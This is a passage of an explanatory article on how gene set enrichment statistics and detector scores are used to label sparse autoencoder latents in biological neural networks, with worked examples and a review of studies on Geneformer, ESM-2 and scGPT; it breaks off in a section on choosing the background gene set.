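# What gene set enrichment analysis teaches about labeling neural network features

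## How a gene list gets a biological label, and how a latent does

Enrichment analysis is a family of statistical methods for interpreting lists of genes. For example, an experiment that compares tumor cells with healthy ones can produce a list of several hundred genes, and few readers could tell from the names alone what the genes have in common. An enrichment method compares the list with a catalog of gene functions and picks out the entries that match it better than expected by chance. Biologists have used these methods since about 2000. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) count about 10,000 articles a year that mention them in the title or abstract, and still find mistakes in published work "at an alarming rate".

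Researchers who study neural networks have more recently run into a similar problem. Some networks learn from protein sequences, DNA or measurements of gene activity in single cells. A technique called the sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the internal state of such a network into thousands of separate units, called latents, which have index numbers but no names. To name them, researchers often use the biologists' catalogs, and in many cases the same statistical tests. How far one can trust the names depends in part on whether this labeling shares the known faults of gene-list studies, which depends on how the two procedures work.

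### Genes, terms and gene sets

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes whose RNA serves as the template for a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. The cells of one body carry nearly the same genes and differ mostly in which ones they express, so expression data are a common source of gene lists. *Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to get a list from these data. The data are a matrix with one row per gene and one column per sample. The researcher runs a test such as the *t*-test on every row to see whether expression differs between two groups of samples, adjusts the results for the number of genes tested, and keeps the genes that pass a threshold.

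The most widely used catalog is the Gene Ontology (GO), which consists of a controlled vocabulary of gene functions, called terms, and records that link these terms to genes. Each term falls under one of three aspects (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). A molecular function is an action that a single gene product (usually a protein) performs, such as "DNA-binding transcription factor activity". A cellular component is a location or a complex, such as the mitochondrion. A biological process is a program that several gene products usually carry out together, such as the tricarboxylic acid cycle, which is central to how cells get energy from nutrients.

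The terms form a hierarchy. "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity", and a process can also be part of a larger process. A gene with a narrow term also counts as a member of the broader terms above it, so terms near the top of the hierarchy have thousands of genes, while many near the bottom have a handful.

An annotation records that a given gene product has the function a given term describes. Each annotation cites evidence, which may be a direct experiment or an inference from, for example, a related gene in another species. Each annotation covers only one characteristic, so a well-studied gene usually has many. In the Consortium's reviewed set for human genes, 84% of protein-coding genes have at least one annotation, and 47% have annotations under all three aspects.

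GO also changes over time. The July 2025 release had 39,906 terms, 25,699 of them biological processes. The 19 June 2026 release had 38,263 terms and about 14.7 million annotations for 1.75 million gene products from 171 species, according to Gene Ontology's notice *Important* (2026). In the three years before July 2025, the Consortium removed more than five times as many terms as it added. It warns that such changes can alter enrichment results, so it asks authors to cite the release they used.

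A gene set is all the genes that share one annotation. Most of the gene sets below come from GO. Other sources include KEGG and Reactome, which are databases of pathways, STRING, which records associations between proteins, and TRRUST, which pairs transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) with the genes they regulate.

### Over-representation analysis

Over-representation analysis (ORA) tests whether a gene list contains more members of a gene set than chance would give. Maleki and colleagues cite a survey of 68 enrichment tools, 40 of which used ORA. ORA needs the list, the gene set, and a background, meaning the genes that could have entered the list. Each background gene is either in the list or not, and either in the gene set or not, so the genes can be counted in a two-by-two table.

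A list of 20 genes might include 3 that carry a GO term covering 200 of the 20,000 genes in the background.

| | In the list | Not in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the term | 3 | 197 | 200 |
| Does not carry the term | 17 | 19,783 | 19,800 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

The null hypothesis of the test is that being in the list has nothing to do with carrying the term. If that is right, the list amounts to 20 genes drawn blindly from the background, without putting any back. Write $N$ for the size of the background, $K$ for the size of the gene set, $n$ for the length of the list and $k$ for the overlap. The hypergeometric distribution then gives the probability of an overlap of exactly $k$:

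$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways of choosing $n$ genes from the background. The numerator counts those that take $k$ genes from inside the gene set and the other $n-k$ from outside it. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the one observed:

$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)}P(X=j)$$

Statisticians know this as the one-sided Fisher exact test. It is one-sided because only a surplus of members counts as evidence, not a shortage.

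In the example the term covers 1% of the background, so a blind draw of 20 genes contains $20\times200/20{,}000=0.2$ of its members on average. The formula gives a probability of 0.818 for an overlap of zero, 0.165 for one, 0.0158 for two, 0.00095 for three and 0.00004 for four or more. The p-value is the sum of the last two, 0.00099, so about one blind draw in a thousand would contain three or more genes with this term.

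Some tools approximate the exact test with the binomial distribution, which treats each of the 20 genes as an independent draw with a 1% chance of success, as if every gene went back into the pool after its draw. In the example, this gives 0.00100, nearly the same as the exact result, because removing 20 genes from 20,000 hardly changes the makeup of the pool.

A p-value of 0.00099 is easy to overinterpret. The overlap is fifteen times what chance predicts (15% of the list against 1% of the background), but 17 of the 20 genes are not annotated with the term. The p-value also depends on very few genes. It would be 0.017 with an overlap of two and 0.18 with an overlap of one, so adding or removing a single gene changes it by a factor of ten or more. The calculation also covers only one term, picked in advance. The same p-value would be weaker evidence if it were the smallest of several thousand.

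ORA ignores the order of the genes, so a gene that barely passed the threshold counts as much as the top gene, and one that barely missed it doesn't count at all. Subramanian and colleagues published gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) in its current form in 2005. As Maleki and colleagues describe it, GSEA uses no threshold. It ranks all measured genes by a score, for instance by how strongly their expression differs between two groups of samples, and goes down the ranking with a running sum. The sum rises at each member of the gene set, by an amount that depends on the gene's score, and falls by a small constant at every other gene. If members and non-members are well mixed, the sum stays near zero, but if members cluster at one end of the ranking, it moves far above or below zero. The enrichment score is the value of the sum at its farthest point from zero, and it lies between −1 and 1.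 Bora and colleagues note that a score of 1 for a set of 15 genes means that these are the 15 top-ranked genes. To judge whether a score is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the sample labels or draws random gene sets, recomputes the score many times, and adjusts for the number of gene sets tested. Many researchers use "GSEA" loosely for all enrichment tests, but here it means only this method.

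### What a latent is

These networks learn from large amounts of unannotated biological data. A protein language model takes a protein as a string of amino acids, called residues, and many such models learn by predicting residues hidden during training. Geneformer, a model of single cells, takes a cell as a list of its expressed genes, ordered by expression. A DNA model takes a sequence of nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Every layer of each network computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each residue, gene or nucleotide in the input. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) analyzed a version of Geneformer with 1,152 activations per gene at each of 18 layers.

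Most of the 1,152 numbers have no single meaning, because each tends to go up and down with several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions gives each concept its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. The network can work despite the overlap if only a few concepts are present at any one position.

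A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_{i}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of that latent, which is zero when the latent plays no part in the sum. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, gives the simplest recipe. An encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix, adds a constant, and sets all negative results to zero, which yields the latent activations. A decoder then computes the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from them. Training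 adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

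A sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. Kendiukhov's dictionary for each layer of Geneformer has 4,608 latents, of which 32 are active at any position. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a larger dictionary, for the protein language model ESMC, that turns 2,560 numbers per residue into 16,384 latents with exactly 64 active.

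Nothing in this training refers to biology. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction with few latents, so researchers have to establish afterwards whether a latent tracks a cell process or a binding site. Their training choices also matter. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies the method to a model of RNA sequences, notes that its latents may be sensitive to the sparsity penalty, the activation threshold, the layer and the way of pooling activations. Researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and much of the literature simply calls them "features", which assumes part of what a label is supposed to show.

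### Turning a latent into a gene list

There are two main routes from a numbered latent to a biological label. In the gene-list route, researchers turn the latent into a list or ranking of genes and run an enrichment test on it. Biologists have used the statistics behind this test for decades, but the way of producing the list is new.

The most direct way is by activation. Each position in Geneformer's input is a gene, so one can record how strongly a latent is active at each gene across many cells. Kendiukhov passed 2,000 cells of K562, a human leukemia cell line, through the model, which gave about four million gene positions per layer. For each latent he took the 20 genes with the highest mean activation and tested them against gene sets from GO, KEGG, Reactome, STRING and TRRUST. He used a one-sided Fisher test with the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) correction, a standard way to limit the share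 of false findings across many tests. One latent in the first layer had CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK among its top genes. These genes are active when cells divide, and the latent was labeled with the corresponding stage of the cell cycle. The list is as long as the one in the worked example above, so an overlap of three or four genes can be enough to produce a label here too, depending on the size of the term and the background.

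This does not work if the model gives one vector for a whole cell, since then no activation belongs to a particular gene. Schuster worked with such vectors and made the list from differences in expression. Her pipeline, scFeatureLens, compares the cells in the top 1% of a latent's activation with up to 1,000 cells in which the latent is zero. A *t*-test compares each gene's model-predicted expression in the two groups. Genes go on the list if their adjusted p-value is below 0.00001 and their expression differs at least twofold; if no gene qualifies, the pipeline relaxes the p-value threshold to 0.05 and drops the twofold requirement. A binomial test, the approximation to ORA described above, compares the list with each GO term that has between 20 and 500 genes among the 13,431 in the data. The pipeline also runs a second test, similar in spirit to GSEA, that needs no list. It ranks all the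 genes by the size of the difference and uses the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether a term's genes tend to rank higher or lower than the rest.

Schuster also tried a variant that intervenes on the latent. She took cells of one type, raised a chosen latent to its maximum, used the model to predict the resulting gene expression, and compared the prediction with the unaltered cells. The gene list consisted of the genes whose expression differed.

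The third way is attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's input contributed to a number inside the network, for instance by removing one input gene at a time and measuring how far the number falls. Applying this to a latent and averaging the results over many cells gives a ranking of the genes that drive it.

These methods can produce different lists for the same latent, and none of them need be wrong. Suppose a latent is active at the positions of ribosomal genes, but only in cells under stress. The activation method would list ribosomal genes. The expression method would compare stressed cells with unstressed ones and would probably list stress-response genes. Attribution would list whichever input genes the model uses to tell the two kinds of cell apart. An enrichment test on any of these lists could return a very small p-value, but the first label would describe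 where the latent is active, the second what else is expressed in the cells where it is active, and the third which inputs make it active.

### Scoring a latent as a detector

The detector route compares the positions where a latent is active with the positions that carry an annotation, without making a gene list. It suits models of proteins and DNA, where databases record which positions in a sequence have a given property. A latent that is active on zinc fingers (small protein folds that hold a zinc atom) and nowhere else would be a perfect zinc finger detector, and one can score how close a real latent comes.

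The scores come from classification. Call a residue a true positive if the latent is active there and the residue carries the annotation, a false positive if the latent is active but the annotation is absent, and a false negative if the annotation is present but the latent is silent. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

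Precision is the share of the latent's active residues that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated residues that the latent is active on. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low unless both are fairly high. A latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 of about 0.02.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to ESM-2, a protein language model, using annotations from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. They drew 50,000 proteins at random and turned the annotations into yes-or-no labels on each residue for 433 concepts, including binding sites, domains and motifs. They scaled each latent's activations to between 0 and 1. For each pair of latent and concept, they tried five thresholds above which the latent counts as active and kept the one with the best F1. A pair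 counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 in each half of the proteins.

Simon and Zou also changed the definition of recall, and their latent 7653 shows why. It is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are parts of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 such proteins in the test set, its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 because the domains are hundreds of residues long. The ordinary formula would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.0. This choice is reasonable for latent 7653, which picks out the domain without error, but it means that a high score no longer implies that a latent covers the region its label names.

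Latents with the same label can also differ considerably. Simon and Zou found three labeled as the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped protein structure in the outer membrane of bacteria. One had an F1 of 0.998 and was active almost only on these barrels. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, were also active on other kinds of beta barrels, so the label was too narrow for them.

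Other studies use the same procedure with different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applies it to HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences. The paper marks each nucleotide of human chromosome 14 by whether it lies in a transcription factor binding site, and counts a latent as active above a fixed threshold of 0.15. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses proteins and Swiss-Prot again, and tries eight thresholds to find the best F1.

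An F1 score measures how well a latent agrees with an annotation, but unlike ORA, it doesn't test whether that agreement could be due to chance. A latent active at every residue would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of residues with the annotation. If that share were one third, its F1 would be 0.5. Most binding sites and motifs cover far less of a protein than that, so the case is extreme, but it shows that an F1 of 0.5 is impressive for a rare annotation and may mean little for a common one. F1 does measure the size of the agreement, though, which a p-value alone does not.

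### Five questions for both routes

Whichever method a researcher uses, the label depends on choices that the formulas don't specify. Five of these choices come up in studies of both gene lists and latents.

1. Which background? The worked example used 20,000 genes, as if every human protein-coding gene could have entered the list. For a latent one might use every gene the model can accept as input, or only the genes that the cells in the sample express. A detector study has to choose as well, since precision depends on which unannotated residues are there to produce false positives.

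2. What counts as an independent observation? The hypergeometric formula treats the 20 genes as 20 separate draws, although cells tend to switch related genes on together. Similar doubts apply to cells from the same donor or culture, and to residues in the same domain or in closely related proteins.

3. How many tests? A study of latents typically compares each of several thousand latents with hundreds or thousands of terms, and may repeat this for every layer, database and activation threshold.

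4. What counts as one finding? A list rich in DNA-binding transcription factors is usually rich in transcription regulators too, and a researcher could report this as one result or as two. Several latents may likewise share a label, or one latent may have dozens.

5. Which genes can be labeled at all? An enrichment test can return only terms that someone has already attached to the genes in question, and a detector can score well only where a database has marked the residues. Some genes and proteins have long records of this kind, others have none.

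## Three views of what a label on a latent should prove

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active mostly at genes for copying DNA, and labels it "DNA replication". The label could mean that the latent's gene list contains more replication genes than chance would put there. It could mean that the latent's activity reliably indicates a replication gene in new data. It could also mean that the model uses the latent to represent DNA replication when it makes predictions. Good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

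Researchers seldom state which claim they mean by a label, but their labeling rules show what evidence they consider sufficient. The three views below are standards of evidence, and one study can use several, since some researchers test their latents beyond what their own rule requires.

### A corrected enrichment test is enough for a working label

On the most permissive view, a label works like an entry in an index. Nobody can read through thousands of numbered latents, so biologists use labels to choose which ones to examine closely. They can then confirm or reject those labels. An enrichment test is good enough for this purpose if its rules are explicit and it corrects for the number of tests.

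Schuster first interpreted latents by hand. She had trained an autoencoder with 10,000 latents, 5,318 of which were ever active, on the representations of bone marrow cells in multiDGD, a model that describes each cell with 20 numbers. To find a latent that tracks red blood cell formation, she looked for those whose average activation was higher in that lineage than in other cells and rose at every stage from stem cell to mature cell. She inspected the 44 that met these criteria and chose latent 2306, because raising it in stem cells shifted those cells furthest toward mature red blood cells.

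Nobody could do this by hand for all 5,318 latents, so scFeatureLens uses its fixed comparison of high-activation and zero-activation cells instead. This takes about 30 seconds per latent, or roughly 44 hours in total.

The pipeline records every GO term with a p-value below 0.01, which is fairly lenient. Suppose the list has 100 genes and a term covers 200 of the 13,431 genes in the data. The expected overlap by chance is 1.5 genes. An overlap of five has a binomial p-value of 0.017 and an overlap of six has 0.004, so six genes out of a hundred are enough for a label. The pipeline also computes a false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings, but it applies the cutoff to the p-value, so the published procedure doesn't quite meet the condition that the test be corrected.

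The average active latent in multiDGD received 95.5 GO terms, and one received 482. Lists this long describe a latent more than they name it, and Schuster uses them that way. She places the latents on a two-dimensional map according to the terms they share, and users can search the map for a subject such as stem cell proliferation. Many latents that are active in only a few cells matched no cell type, and she argues that the usual analysis of the model's representation would have missed them. If the aim is to find leads like these, some wrong labels are acceptable.

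Scale is an even stronger argument in Kendiukhov's work, which applied one procedure to every layer of Geneformer and of scGPT, another single-cell model. The two atlases contain about 107,000 active latents, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about nine working years. A fixed rule also makes layers and models comparable, so Kendiukhov could report that 29% to 59% of latents received a label, depending on the model and layer. Geneformer's labels also shift from molecular machinery such as DNA repair in the early layers to broader processes such as cell differentiation around layer 11.

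His rule is also stricter about multiple tests, since it keeps only labels that pass the BH correction at 0.05. If the p-values are sound, at most about 5% of those labels should be false.

Even a label that passes can need careful reading. Latent 1116 in the first layer of Geneformer has ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1 among its top genes and is labeled "B cell activation". These activations all came from K562 cells, a myeloid leukemia line that contains no B cells, so the label can't describe what the cells were doing. At most it describes a group of genes that B cells also use, since JAK1 and SQSTM1 are active in many types of cell. A biologist who knows the cell line would quickly notice this mismatch, which a count of labels doesn't reveal.

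### Better gene lists for the same test

The quality of an enrichment label depends on the gene list, and a comparison of expression lists every gene that differs between two groups of cells, whether or not it influences the latent. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, therefore rank genes by attribution. They study scGPT and scVI, a smaller model that represents each cell with 50 numbers, on two large collections of immune cells. Their procedure has five steps:

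1. Pick the 10 cells in which the latent is most active.
2. For each one, find the three cells that are closest to it in the model's representation and in which the latent is zero. These are the counterfactual cells.
3. Replace the expression of one gene with its value in a counterfactual cell, run the altered cell through the model and the autoencoder, and record how far the latent's activation falls. Repeat for every gene.
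4. Average the results over all pairs of cells, which gives one score per gene.
5. Rank the genes by this score, run GSEA against the biological processes in GO, and keep the process with the highest enrichment score.

In symbols, if $z(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of the latent for cell $\mathbf{x}$, the score of gene $l$ for one pair of cells is

$$a_l=z(\mathbf{x}^p)-z(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^p)$$

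where $\mathbf{x}^p$ is the active cell and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^p$ is the same cell with the expression of gene $l$ taken from the counterfactual cell.

If the latent is active in dividing T cells, the nearest silent cell is probably a T cell that isn't dividing. The two express the same T cell genes at similar levels, so swapping those genes changes little, and the genes for cell division rank highest. A comparison with silent cells of all types would have put T cell genes on the list as well. Swapping genes one at a time takes a lot of computation, though. scGPT takes 1,200 genes per cell, so 30 pairs of cells need up to 36,000 runs of the model for a single latent.

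To check the ranking, Claye and colleagues replaced genes cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and watched the latent's activation fall. It fell faster when they ranked genes by attribution than by the size of the difference in expression. This is good evidence that the two methods find different genes, but the test somewhat favors attribution because it uses the same kind of replacement that produced the attribution scores.

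The authors call a label weak if its p-value is below 0.005 and strong if it is below 0.00005 (a figure caption gives 0.005 for both). They mention no correction for the number of GO terms, so their rule is looser than Kendiukhov's on this point.

They also asked an immunologist to interpret 20 random latents and 20 random neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. The immunologist found the latents easier to interpret, and GSEA also gave more labels to latents than to neurons. Some of their published examples allow a comparison of the two kinds of label:

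| Latent | Immunologist's label | GSEA label |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, 28 | Terminal differentiation of keratinized squamous epithelia | Keratinocyte differentiation |
| scVI, 9 | Activated antigen-presenting cells | Positive regulation of canonical NF-kappaB signal transduction |
| scVI, 13 | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells | Positive regulation of immune response |

The two labels for latent 28 agree closely. For latent 13, the GSEA label is true of many immune cells and much less informative than the immunologist's. GO describes what genes do and has no terms for cell types, so the test could not have returned "plasmacytoid dendritic cells" however good the ranking was. Claye and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and treat enrichment as one of two complementary ways to interpret a latent. Their study used a single expert and 20 latents per model, so it can't show how often the two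 methods disagree.

The case for working labels depends on someone checking them. An enrichment label takes little effort to produce, anyone can recompute it, and a wrong one does little harm if a biologist checks it before using it. It does more harm if it goes straight into a count of the concepts a model has learned, because no one will look at it again.

### A latent should be scored as a detector on held-out data

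An enrichment test ignores the genes in the list that don't carry the term. It also typically uses the same data that produced the list, so it can't show whether the label would hold elsewhere. People who rely on a label, for instance to annotate a new protein, need to know how often the latent is active where the label doesn't apply, how often it is inactive where the label does, and whether these rates hold for proteins that weren't used to choose the label.

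Simon and Zou built their evaluation around these questions. They used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train 20 sparse autoencoders per layer with different settings, each with 10,240 latents, on five million protein sequences.
2. Split the 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, all shorter than 1,024 residues, into a validation half and a test half. Keep the concepts that have more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues in the validation half.
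3. On a fifth of the validation half, find the best F1 score for each concept, and keep the autoencoder with the highest average for each layer.
4. Score every pair of latent and concept on the whole validation half.
5. Score the pairs that passed 0.5 again on the test half, and count those that pass there too.

The last step is needed because the search is so large. With 10,240 latents, 433 concepts and five thresholds, there are about 22 million scores per layer, and some will be high by luck. A pair that scores high by luck is unlikely to do so again on 25,000 other proteins. However, the two halves are random samples of the same database, so related proteins can fall in both. Passing the test half shows that a match isn't an accident of the sample, but not that it extends to unfamiliar families of proteins.

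### What counting recall by domain changes

Simon and Zou count recall by domain, which let latent 7653 pass, but they compute precision over residues. If a latent is active on at least one residue in every annotated domain, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is $2p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is its precision. This score exceeds 0.5 when precision exceeds one third, so almost two thirds of the residues where the latent is active can lie outside the annotation.

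Touching every domain is also easy when domains are long. A latent that was active at a random 1% of residues would hit a domain of 300 residues about 95% of the time. With ordinary recall, its F1 could not exceed 0.02. With recall counted by domain, only low precision keeps it from matching. Its precision is usually low enough to do so, because a random latent's precision equals the share of residues with the annotation, which is far below one third for most concepts. For long domains, then, a match is mostly evidence of precision, and the F1 score adds little.

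### What the detector scores showed

In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched at least one Swiss-Prot concept in both halves, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. Each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the shares are closer, at about 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence for the autoencoder, because its latents matched up to 143 different concepts and the neurons matched 15.

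As a control, Simon and Zou also shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and bias vectors, which kept the model's architecture but removed what it had learned. They trained autoencoders on the shuffled model and scored them in the same way. No latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched single types of amino acid. A shuffled network still receives a different input vector for each amino acid, so an autoencoder can recover which one is present even if the network has learned nothing. A latent labeled "cysteine" is therefore weak evidence about what a protein model has learned, even if its F1 score is nearly perfect, while a latent for zinc fingers is much better evidence.

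*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, a 2025 study of the small DNA model HyenaDNA, follows the same method but describes no held-out split and no shuffled model. It trained 8,192 latents on the model's third layer and compared them with binding sites from JASPAR, a database of the DNA patterns that transcription factors bind. Some latents matched single nucleotides, such as latent 357, which peaks at cytosines along a stretch of 500 nucleotides. Others matched the binding patterns of particular transcription factors with fairly high precision and variable recall. These binding-site matches are the more interesting result, because the control on ESM-2 produced latents similar to the nucleotide ones from a network that had learned nothing. It is unknown whether a control would produce the binding-site matches too.

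An apparent false positive can also turn out to be a gap in the database. Latent 939 in ESM-2 marks one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that it was strongly active on a protein where Swiss-Prot recorded no such motif but InterPro, another protein database, did. They found a similar case with latent 436 and the peptidase S1 domain. One attraction of the detector view is that researchers can use a latent that matches an annotation well to make specific predictions about proteins nobody has annotated yet. But if they may reclassify false positives as gaps in the database, they need an outside source such as InterPro to decide which ones qualify, or precision would lose its meaning.

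The same standard can apply to labels that don't come from a database. Swiss-Prot concepts cover fewer than 20% of the latents across layers, so Simon and Zou gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, information on about 40 proteins with different levels of activation and asked it to describe what each latent responds to. They then gave it the description and a new set of proteins, and asked it to predict the latent's highest activation on each protein. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was only weakly related to how well a latent matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so a latent without a database label can still have a testable description. Latent 8386, for example, responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot does not annotate. The language model also saw the Swiss-Prot records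 of the new proteins, so the median of 0.72 measures how useful the description is to a reader who already knows a good deal about each protein.

Claye and colleagues ran a related check on the latents themselves in single-cell models. They trained separate autoencoders on their two collections of immune cells and paired the latents whose directions were most alike. The pairs matched more closely for scVI than for scGPT, whose inputs for the two collections shared only 250 genes. The closest pairs often shared a few of their ten most important genes. One pair shared none, but its genes came from the same family, so the same label might fit both latents. Comparing gene names would not have shown this.

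### A label needs a matched null and a successful prediction

Some people want more than enrichment or detection scores, because a gene list can be enriched, and a detector accurate, for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. They want a label to do better than a matched null (a comparison that shares everything with the real case except the property in question) and to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the latent.

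ORA already has a null, a blind draw of genes from the background. But a latent's gene list is never a blind draw, because the latent was trained on real cells, in which genes rise and fall together. Beating a blind draw shows that the list has some structure, and almost any list from real biology does. Other comparisons answer more specific questions:

| Comparison | What it shares with the real case | What a win would show |
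|---|---|---|
| Random genes from the background | Length of the list | The list is not a blind draw |
| Single neurons of the same model | Model, data and scoring | The autoencoder adds something |
| Autoencoder trained on a shuffled model | Data, architecture and scoring | The label depends on what the model learned |
| A simple tool, such as a search for similar sequences | Sequences and annotations | The label needs the model at all |

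The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose half the latents of a single-cell model receive a GO label after a proper correction. If 2% of latents receive one when the autoencoder is trained on a shuffled version of the model, the labels are evidence about the effect of training. If 45% do, most of the labels probably reflect the input data and the test, even though every p-value is correct.

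Simon and Zou's study includes the second and third comparisons in the table but not the fourth. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praise the neurons and the shuffled model as baselines but ask why the Nudix protein had no annotation. Biologists usually annotate a new protein by running BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences, and copying the annotations of the closest matches. The reviewers suspect this would have worked here. If so, latent 939 is still an accurate Nudix detector, but its accuracy shows only that the model has picked up a similarity that a much simpler program also finds.

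The reason to demand an intervention is that a latent can track a process perfectly without the model using it. Imagine two latents that are both active on the same replication genes, but later layers use only the first. Both would have the same gene lists and F1 scores. Setting the first to zero would change the model's predictions for replication genes, but setting the second to zero would change nothing. If the label is supposed to describe the model, only the first should get it. Kendiukhov accepts this point. He writes that annotation and co-activation "establish correlation between features and biology, but not causation", and he switched off 50 labeled latents and compared others with gene-knockdown experiments.

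It also matters whether the intervention comes before or after the label. Claye and colleagues intervene on input genes, which shows what drives the latent but not what effects the latent has. Schuster raises the latent itself. When she raised latent 2306 in four kinds of cell, the GO terms of the genes that changed involved ion balance and gas transport, which fit red blood cells. However, she had chosen this latent from the 44 candidates because raising it moved stem cells toward red blood cells, and the GO terms then came from the intervention. The result is a useful description of what the latent does, but it isn't a test that the label could have failed.

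Simon and Zou's work on glycine comes closer to such a test. Three of their latents are active on glycine, an amino acid, where it occurs at every third position in collagen-like proteins. If these latents represent the period, raising them at one glycine should increase the model's predicted probability of glycine three positions later. It did, and the effect continued over several more repeats, weakening each time. Three other latents, which respond to glycine in general, had an effect only at the position where the researchers raised them. The experiment therefore distinguished "glycine" from "glycine at every third position", two labels that could look alike in a list of active residues. Simon and Zou chose this example because it is easy to measure, and acknowledge that more complex concepts are harder.

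The main objection to requiring interventions is that, for a latent labeled "binding site" or "immune response", it is not obvious which of the model's outputs should change, or by how much. A null result is also hard to interpret, because if several latents carry the same information, switching off one may change nothing even though the model uses all of them. Kendiukhov lists the lack of tests on combinations of latents as a limitation of his study. A biologist who only wants candidate genes could also reply that it doesn't matter whether the model uses a latent, as long as the latent points to something real in cells. That reply is reasonable when the goal is discovery, but it doesn't support a claim about the model, such as "the model has learned the cell cycle".

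### What the views share and where they part

All three views depend on the same databases, and a missing label isn't evidence that a latent is meaningless under any of them. Claye and colleagues found that nearly half of their latents could not be labeled by either the expert or the enrichment test, and they suggest that limits in current biological knowledge may explain some of these. Kendiukhov found that 95% to 98.5% of his unlabeled latents tend to be active together with labeled ones. He warns that this may be almost unavoidable, since 6 to 12 groups cover nearly all the latents in a layer, and he doesn't count it as proof of biological meaning.

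The three views differ on what should count against a label. In the ORA example, 17 of the 20 genes in the list were not annotated with the term. These genes don't count against the label in an enrichment test if the overlap is large enough, but a detector score would count every corresponding position as a false positive. Someone who wants the label to describe the model may care less about the 17 genes than about whether switching off the latent changes the model's predictions for the other three.

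The three views also differ on what fixing the statistics could achieve. Suppose that a better choice of background raises the p-value of the "DNA replication" latent from 0.001 to 0.2. Under the enrichment view, the label should be dropped, because the test was its only evidence. Under the detector view, the label could survive if the latent still picks out replication genes in new cells with few false positives. Under the view that the label describes the model's own computation, the new p-value removes one reason to try the intervention, but the intervention's result would still determine whether the label is right.

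## The choice of gene list and background

Over-representation analysis compares a gene list with a random draw from the background. The comparison is fair only if every gene in the background could have entered the list, which isn't true in most experiments. RNA sequencing of liver cells can't show a change in a gene that liver cells never express. Latents have the same limit. Geneformer's input contains only the genes that a cell expresses, so no latent can be active at a gene that is silent in all the sampled cells.

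### Genes that could never enter the list

In the worked example at the start, three of the 20 listed genes carried a term that covers 200 of 20,000 background genes, and the p-value was 0.00099. Now suppose that the experiment could detect only 8,000 genes, 180 of which carry the term. The list and the overlap stay the same, and only the background changes:

$$p=\sum_{j=3}^{20}\frac{\binom{180}{j}\binom{7820}{20-j}}{\binom{8000}{20}}=0.0096$$

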